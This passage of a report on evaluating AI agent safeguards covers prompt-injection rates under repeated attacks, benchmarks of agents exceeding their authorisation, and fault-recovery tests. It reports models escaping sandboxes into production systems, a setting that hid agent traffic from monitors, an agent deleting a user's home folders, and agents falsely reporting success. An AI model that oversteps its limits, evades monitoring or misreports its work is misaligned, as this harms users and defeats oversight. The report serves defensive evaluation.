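The measured rate is lower, even though the attackers could adapt. One likely reason is that successes cluster, as unsafe answers do in resampling. If only one scenario in 15 were vulnerable, with a 1.5% success rate per attempt, the average would still be 0.1%, but 100 independent attempts would succeed in only about 5% of scenarios. Rounding could also explain the gap, since a single-attempt rate of 0.06% would give 5.8% after 100 independent attempts. The comparison therefore doesn't show that adapting is useless. But the risk from repeated attacks can't be calculated from the single-attempt rate alone, which here was at least 50 times lower.

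The clustering is clearer in an older model, Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would have been 38% for ten and 99% for 100. Newer models do better. The Decoder reports success rates after 15 attempts of 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5.

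A useful test report states who the attackers were, how many attempts they had, and what they knew about the barrier. According to Rashidi, every paper on isolation or access control in his survey tested its defence against attacks that its own authors had built. Sandbox-escape benchmarks use deliberately weakened environments, so they measure the model's skill more than the security of any particular company's sandbox.

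### Legitimate work that the barrier blocks

A filter that blocks everything would pass all these tests, so the owner also has to run the same version, with the same settings, on ordinary work. Rashidi cites results for Agent-Sentry, a system that compares an agent's actions with patterns from past runs. It stopped 94.3% of prompt injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs. At that rate, if the shop's agent did 20 harmless jobs a day, the filter would wrongly block about one of them.

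The ordinary work should include legitimate jobs that look suspicious, such as a half-price sale or a correct clean-up of test orders. These are rare, so a filter could block all of them and still have a very low false alarm rate. The test should also continue after each block to see whether the agent finishes the job in a permitted way, gives up or finds a way around the barrier. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, judge a proposed change against two limits declared in advance, a maximum for harm and a minimum for successful work.

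### Damage inside the barrier

The owner can measure what damage remains possible by assuming that the barrier works perfectly and the agent is hostile. A tester then takes the agent's place on a copy of the shop, with the same tools and permissions, and does as much harm as possible in a fixed time.

The owner can calculate the possible loss from refunds using the limits on their size and rate. If nothing limits price changes, the loss depends on, for example, how many customers buy a lamp priced at a penny before the owner notices.

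Anthropic acknowledges that a compromised Claude could damage anything in the folder that a Cowork user has shared, and connectors give Claude access to other services as well. A test run before the user adds an email connector therefore underestimates the damage Claude could do afterwards.

### Agents with nothing in their way

A barrier's failure rate has to be combined with how often an agent runs into the barrier. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents exceed their authorisation when no technical barrier stops them. They collected 44 documented cases and wrote a contract for each, listing the user's request, the criteria for finishing the task and the specific actions the request did not authorise. In one case, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the fix,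 but also posts the user's code on the forum from the user's account.

They built AuthorizationBench, a benchmark of 286 tasks, by varying these cases. They ran every task with each combination of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, 6,864 runs in total. A language model judged each run, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97% of its verdicts on authorisation.

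Agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. More reasoning made no overall difference. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led to more violations than malicious instructions (23.5% compared with 17.6%), so a test that uses only malicious instructions would miss many violations. Agents that consulted the user before finishing had a violation rate of 14.0%, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't, though this doesn't prove that consulting the user caused the difference.

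These figures measure what an agent tends to do when only its instructions restrain it, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the forbidden actions possible. A barrier's failure rate is instead the share of attempted forbidden actions that it lets through. If an agent oversteps in 19.2% of tasks and a filter misses 17% of such actions, as auto mode did in Anthropic's test, about 3.3% of tasks will include an unauthorised action. This is only a rough illustration, because the two tests used different actions.

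The rate in everyday work could be lower, because the tasks come from cases where agents went wrong, or higher, because the tasks were short and the judge counted only the actions listed in each contract. The rate also depends on how the request is worded. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code took unauthorised actions in 0.0% of tasks when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, and in 17.1% when it didn't. The shop's owner should therefore test with requests worded the way people write them.

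### Testing the live system

A barrier can pass every test on a copy of a system and still fail on the live system because the settings differ. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at Anthropic. The company had mistakenly left machines for cybersecurity tests connected to the internet, and models that should have been isolated broke into the production systems of three organisations.

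A *configuration audit* compares the settings in use with the intended ones. The shop's owner could list every credential the agent can read, check what each one permits and remove whatever the agent does not need for its tasks. At PocketOS, this would have revealed that the domain token could delete storage volumes. For AI companies, Charnock and colleagues suggest checking which agents run without a sandbox, what data can leave each environment and how staff approve additional permissions.

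An audit can miss a flaw in correctly configured software. OpenAI's models escaped from a test sandbox through a vulnerable package proxy, a program that relays software downloads. Finding that kind of flaw in advance usually requires attacking the running system.

Charnock and colleagues propose *embedded assessments*, in which a company gives independent evaluators employee-like access to its systems, staff and records. The evaluators could instruct capable models to try to escape the sandboxes the company actually uses. They could also check whether agents can obtain credentials their tasks don't require, and how long a successful escape goes unnoticed.

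The strongest evidence for this approach comes from tests of monitoring. In March 2026, one evaluator from METR, an organisation that assesses AI models, spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitors. METR found that changing one setting on an agent's machine mislabelled the agent's traffic, so the monitors could miss it. An outsider who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure would have had little chance of finding this. Charnock and colleagues know of no embedded assessment that has covered sandboxes and permissions. Such an assessment would reveal sensitive details of a company's defences to the evaluators and could disrupt real work.

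### When a result expires

A test result applies to one combination of model, harness, tools and permissions. *SNARE* (2026) measured how often 20 pairings of agent and model took unauthorised actions on harmless coding tasks, and the rates ranged from 4.8% to 57.2%. The harness can affect the rate even when the model is the same. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs with OpenAI's harness and 18.9% with Anthropic's.

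A new model needs new measurements of failures and false blocks. It also needs a new coverage test because, as Anthropic notes, more capable models are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal. A new tool or permission can open new paths and increase the possible damage. The company that runs a remote tool can also change it without the owner's involvement at any time after the owner has approved it.

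Old logs can reduce the need for new testing. Zhao and colleagues show that if a filter ends a task when it detects a risky call, the owner can replay the logs to find where a stricter version would have ended each task. The logs must record when any harm occurred, because ending a task prevents only later harm. Without that timing, the upper limit they could certify for the harm rate was up to 2.5 times as high.

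Logs alone cannot show what happens after a filter refuses a call and lets the agent try again, because they do not contain the agent's next move. Zhao and colleagues tested two proposed filters of this kind using 7,200 logged runs. They restarted only the runs that each filter would have blocked, from saved states, and reached the same decisions as a live test while using half as many agent calls. This method works only if everything else stays the same. If the provider has since replaced the model without changing its name, the logs come from a different agent than the one being restarted.

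## How is a recovery mechanism tested, and how well does recovery work?

Testing a recovery mechanism requires letting the harm happen first, so the owner needs a copy of the shop, a fault to put into it, and a precise definition of recovery.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises testers to state a recovery claim in terms they can observe, naming the fault and the state or outside effect that the mechanism protects. "The shop recovers from crashes" is too vague to test. A testable version is "If the harness crashes while charging a card, it finishes the order after a restart, and the payment provider's ledger shows exactly one charge."

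### Six measures

Suppose a tester deletes 4,000 orders from the copy at 12:00. The job that compares orders with payments raises an alarm at 12:10, and by 12:14 the harness has restored the database from a checkpoint saved at 11:30. But 25 customers paid for orders after 11:30, and the restored database doesn't include those orders. Somebody re-creates them from the payment records by 12:40. Meanwhile, the warehouse has skipped 60 parcels.

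| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the fault to the alarm | 10 minutes |
| Time to restore | From the alarm until the safety requirements hold again | 30 minutes |
| Good work lost | Correct changes that the restore discards | 25 orders |
| Harm left behind | Damage that remains after the restore | 60 late parcels |
| Share recovered | Faults after which the requirements hold again ÷ all faults | Needs many trials |
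| False restores | Restores when nothing was wrong | Needs ordinary days |

The database restore took four minutes, but the shop took 30 minutes to meet its requirements again. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against confusing these two times, because a system can restart quickly and then produce duplicate effects for several minutes.

Database engineers often set limits in advance on how long a recovery may take (the recovery-time objective) and how much recent work it may lose (the recovery-point objective). If the shop's owner will accept losing at most five minutes of orders, engineers can rule out half-hourly checkpoints without running a test.

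A recovery rate depends heavily on which failures are in the denominator. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026) define the recovery success rate as recovered failures divided by *detected* failures. If a tester injects 100 faults, the detector detects 60 and the harness repairs 57, the rate is 95%, although 43 faults remain. They therefore also report a silent failure rate, the share of completed outputs that are wrong but were not detected as wrong.

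The owner has to run the detector on ordinary days to count false restores. A job that runs every ten minutes makes 144 checks a day. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it would trigger an average of about 1.4 needless restores a day, and each could discard genuine orders.

### Injecting faults

*Fault injection* means deliberately causing a known fault at a chosen moment. A tester can stop the harness between a payment and its record, return an error from a tool, or change a number in a tool's answer. Because the tester knows when the fault began and what it changed, they can easily measure the delay and the remaining damage. However, the share of faults recovered applies only to the faults the tester chose, not to the mix that occurs in everyday work.

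Xu fixed the model's proposed actions before injecting faults, so any difference between trials came from the harness. This works well for testing a harness, but it doesn't show how an agent reacts to an error. Testing that requires running the agent live, and its behaviour then varies from run to run.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found that two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A tester who compared each faulted run with a single clean run would therefore blame the fault for differences that would often have occurred anyway. The comparison needs repeated clean runs as well as repeated faulted ones. Injecting several faults in a row is also worthwhile, because leftovers from one recovery, such as a stale lock, can interfere with the next.

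After the run, the tester has to inspect the database and the payment ledger, because agents often report success after duplicating an action or inventing a result. The final state can still hide harm, such as a double charge that the agent later refunded, so a full test also needs a log of every effect during the run.

### UndoBench

An ordinary success rate combines the ability to do a task with the ability to finish it after something breaks. Suppose that, without faults, one agent completes half its tasks and another completes all of them, but the first recovers from every fault and the second from only half. Both will succeed 50% of the time when a tester injects a fault into every task.

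Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, separate the two with paired runs. An agent attempts the same task twice from the same starting conditions, once without a fault and once with one. Their main measure counts only the pairs in which the agent succeeded without the fault:

*conditional recovery* = pairs that succeed both with and without the fault ÷ pairs that succeed without it

A faulted run succeeds only if it reaches the goal with no missing or duplicate effects. Programs check this against both the final state and a log of requests.

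The main study used 12 tasks, including a subscription renewal, a wire transfer and a database migration. In the fault it tested, the service completed the action but its confirmation was lost. Agents were run in 2,880 pairs, once without the fault and once with it. They succeeded without the fault in 2,406 pairs (83.5%), and in 1,124 of those they also succeeded with it, a conditional recovery rate of 46.7%. With naive retry, where the harness resends a failed request up to three times, 53.3% of trials produced a duplicate effect.

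The main study used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Sah and colleagues then repeated it with two newer commercial ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 80.7% of the tasks without a fault and GLM-5.2 completed 77.7%, but with naive retry their conditional recovery was only 21.1% and 21.9%. The table combines the results for each pair of models:

| Recovery method | Small models: recovered | Small models: duplicates | Newer models: recovered | Newer models: duplicates |
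|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 42.8% | 53.3% | 21.5% | 58.4% |
| Idempotency keys, where supported | 53.5% | 45.4% | 33.2% | 47.8% |
| Local journal of requests | 43.9% | 51.7% | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| Idempotency keys at every service | Not tested | Not tested | 97.2% | 0% |

The journal achieved little because it recorded what the harness had sent, and the harness could not query the service for the outcome. Keys had a modest effect at first because only three of the 12 tasks used a service that supported them. Once Sah and colleagues added key support to all 12, duplicates disappeared. The few remaining failures came from empty or invalid model replies.

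The 46.7% therefore mostly reflects the services. With naive retry, the small models always recovered in three of the 11 tasks they could complete, and never in five. A different selection of tasks could give a very different average, even if the same 12 tasks are run thousands of times. For the same reason, the small models' 10.7-point gain from keys is uncertain, with a 95% interval from zero to 24 points.

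The newer models' low scores don't show that they reason badly about faults, because these methods resend requests by rule and leave a model little opportunity to check first. In Li's tests, frontier models nearly always checked first.

### When the fault strikes

Sah and colleagues also moved the fault to other moments. The table shows conditional recovery for the newer models on four tasks with several steps:

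| Recovery method | Before the action | Partway through | After the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Idempotency keys, where supported | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Local journal | 76.7% | 0% | 45.6% |
| Check, then retry | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

Resending a request is safe if the fault occurs before the action, because nothing has happened yet. A fault partway through the action leaves the system in an unintended state that resending does not repair.

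Checking first helped with an interrupted action in only one of the four tasks. In that task, the harness detected that a new cloud service was already running and went on to the next step. In another task, a lock file left by the version control program Git blocked every further attempt. The harness needed permission to remove the file as well as the ability to inspect the repository.

The check-first method also shows how a test can make a mechanism look better than it is. With the small models, it recovered from every lost confirmation in the 11 tasks they could complete. But in seven of those tasks, it had no way to check whether the action had happened, so it did not resend. When a confirmation is lost, the action has already happened, so a harness that never retried would do just as well. To detect such a harness, the tester must also inject faults before the action, when failing to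 retry leaves the work undone. The check-first method did about as well as naive retry in that test, so it was not just refusing to retry.

### Does advice help an agent recover?

When a tool fails, the harness can tell the agent what to do next. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested whether this helps. Agents worked on an isolated copy of GitLab, a platform for managing code. They had to read files, create one issue (an entry in the project's list of problems), write a report and verify the result. The faults included temporary refusals for sending requests too quickly, server errors and a forged verification.

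If the agent tried to finish with steps still missing, it received either a neutral message offering another turn or advice that listed the unfinished steps. Gupta planned 216 matched pairs for each of three models. Compared with the neutral message, advice changed the success rate by:

- −8.33 percentage points for GPT-4o mini
- 0.00 points for GPT-4.1 mini
- +1.06 points for GPT-4.1

Some runs have no known outcome, so the last two results are inconclusive. In 20 pairs, GPT-4o mini succeeded with the neutral message but failed with advice. In all 20, the refusal would have cleared after one or five seconds, but the agent with advice called no further tools and reported the task incomplete. The advice ended with an instruction to "report incomplete" if a step remained blocked, which may have encouraged the agent to give up, although Gupta could not isolate the cause.

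These models are old, but the loss was similar, at 7.9 points, in a separate experiment with GPT-6.1 Sol. In that experiment, advice never did better than the neutral message and did worse in 17 pairs, all during bursts of server errors.

Gupta later tested a revised policy that added information from the harness's records to its advice, such as the number of an issue the agent had created before the reply was lost. GPT-4o mini reached the correct final state in 82 of 96 runs, compared with 72 when it received a neutral message. Results for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 hardly changed, because they already completed the recoverable cases without advice. The test did not separate the effect of the information from the effect of the advice.

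When a service simply refuses a request, a rule in the harness may be enough. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4o mini met every requirement in 21 of 48 runs with rate-limit errors, and one automatic retry raised this to 46. Retrying worked much better here than in UndoBench's main study because a refusal means the service did not act, whereas after a lost confirmation it may have acted already.

Gupta also checked how the agents did the work. Of 1,879 runs with a known outcome, 318 ended in the correct state but failed the full requirements. All 318 lacked a valid final answer, and 311 had also skipped files the agent was supposed to read. The test supplied the text for the issue and the report, so skipping the files did no harm there. In the shop, an agent that restores a price without reading the current price list might get the price right once by luck.

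### Faults without an error message

The agents in Gupta's rate-limit tests received an error. Kraishan compared three such "loud" faults (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) with a "quiet" one, in which a tool returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. Six models made 1,920 attempts at 24 multi-step tasks.

Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with a loud fault, 58.8% of trials with a quiet one, and 26.8% of comparable cases where the tool had worked correctly. A harness that restored a checkpoint after every report would therefore undo a lot of good work.

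Recovery looked better than detection. After a quiet fault, the final state matched a clean run in 60.4% of trials, close to the 63.3% rate at which two clean runs matched each other. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%. But this measure covers only what the agent changed. If the shop's agent reads a stock count of 12 instead of 20 and passes it on to a customer, the customer gets the wrong answer even though the database is still correct.

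Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families and found no clear difference in recovery. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The models tested included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, so the strongest current models may do better.

Telling agents to check each result didn't help either. Two Claude models noticed 59.6% of quiet faults when the prompt included this instruction and 60.6% when it didn't. A separate check in the harness seems more promising. Kaynar and colleagues base recovery decisions on the tools' actual outputs instead of the agent's reflections, because a quiet fault leaves no error for the agent to reflect on. The shop's harness could, for example, compare each stock count with the previous count and the sales since then.

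### What users report

Laboratory tests use faults that somebody chose. To find evidence from real use, *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) searched for public reports about 50 systems: 26 coding agents, 12 open-source programs for running long-lived agents, and 12 research systems.

The search found 128 reports of somebody using a recovery or safety mechanism in real work. Hapuarachchi defines these mechanisms broadly, including approval prompts and sandboxes as well as checkpoints and rollback. The system recovered fully in 19 reports and partly in 54. Recovery failed in 45, and the outcome was unclear in 10.

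Mechanisms that restore state performed worst. Resuming from a checkpoint fully recovered the run in one of 27 reports, and rollback did so in one of 15. Some users could resume a session only after deleting old lock files by hand, and others found that the resumed session had lost its settings.

Rollback also destroyed good work when a user of the coding agent Aider ran its undo command to remove a bad edit and lost their own uncommitted changes. Kilo Code's revert command undid the main agent's edits but not those of its subagents. Approvals can also lead to damage that the software's rules permit. A Gemini CLI user chose "allow always" for a stuck package installation, and the agent then ran a command that deleted the user's home folders.

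Logs had the best results, with full recovery in seven of 25 reports and no outright failures. They helped people find out what had happened and repair the damage, though a log restores nothing by itself.

None of the 38 non-research systems offered a way to compensate for an agent's effects on external services. Two of them, Langflow and Letta, could clean up their own records when a later step failed.

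These counts are not failure rates, because for 98 of the 128 reports the only evidence from users was GitHub issues, which people mostly write when something has broken. Each system also contributes at most one report per mechanism, so the 27 checkpoint reports cover 27 systems and are not a random sample of attempts to resume.

Language models also labeled the reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra graded the evidence separately and gave the same grade in 298 of 400 cases. Models then resolved the disagreements. Hapuarachchi checked every final label against its source, but no second person did. The reports are good evidence of how recovery goes wrong, but much weaker evidence of how often it does.

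### Why developers' figures look better

Research papers rarely measure recovery in full. The survey *Always-On Agents* found that 27 of 435 works included any kind of rollback. None reported all three of how often recovery succeeded after corruption, how much state it lost and what it cost. The count of 27 is an estimate, because two coders who labelled a sample agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that at least one of them had marked as including rollback. The count also combines easy cases, such as reverting a stored fact, with hard ones, such as undoing a payment. The survey covers work up to June 2026, so it does not include UndoBench.

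Where developers do report a success rate, it can be very high. Suresh Babu and Agrawal's system diagnoses each failure and picks a matching response, such as repairing an argument or fetching fresh data. It completed 98.8% of 100 tasks with injected faults, but plain retrying completed 94.5%, so most of those tasks did not require sophisticated recovery. The difference was larger when each method had only one recovery attempt; the system completed 94.0% and retrying completed 85.3%. The system handles only the classes of failure that its designers defined in advance.

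*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a prototype that takes a snapshot before an agent's tool call and treats the call like a database transaction, which either completes or leaves no change. According to Rashidi, every rollback succeeded in the prototype's own evaluation, which used one testbed and one model, Minimind-MoE.

The strength of such a result depends on the number of trials, as with a barrier's clean record, and on what counts as success. The shop's test would count as a success if the only requirement were to restore the saved state, because the harness restored the 11:30 checkpoint exactly. But 25 paid orders were missing from that checkpoint, and 60 parcels were late.
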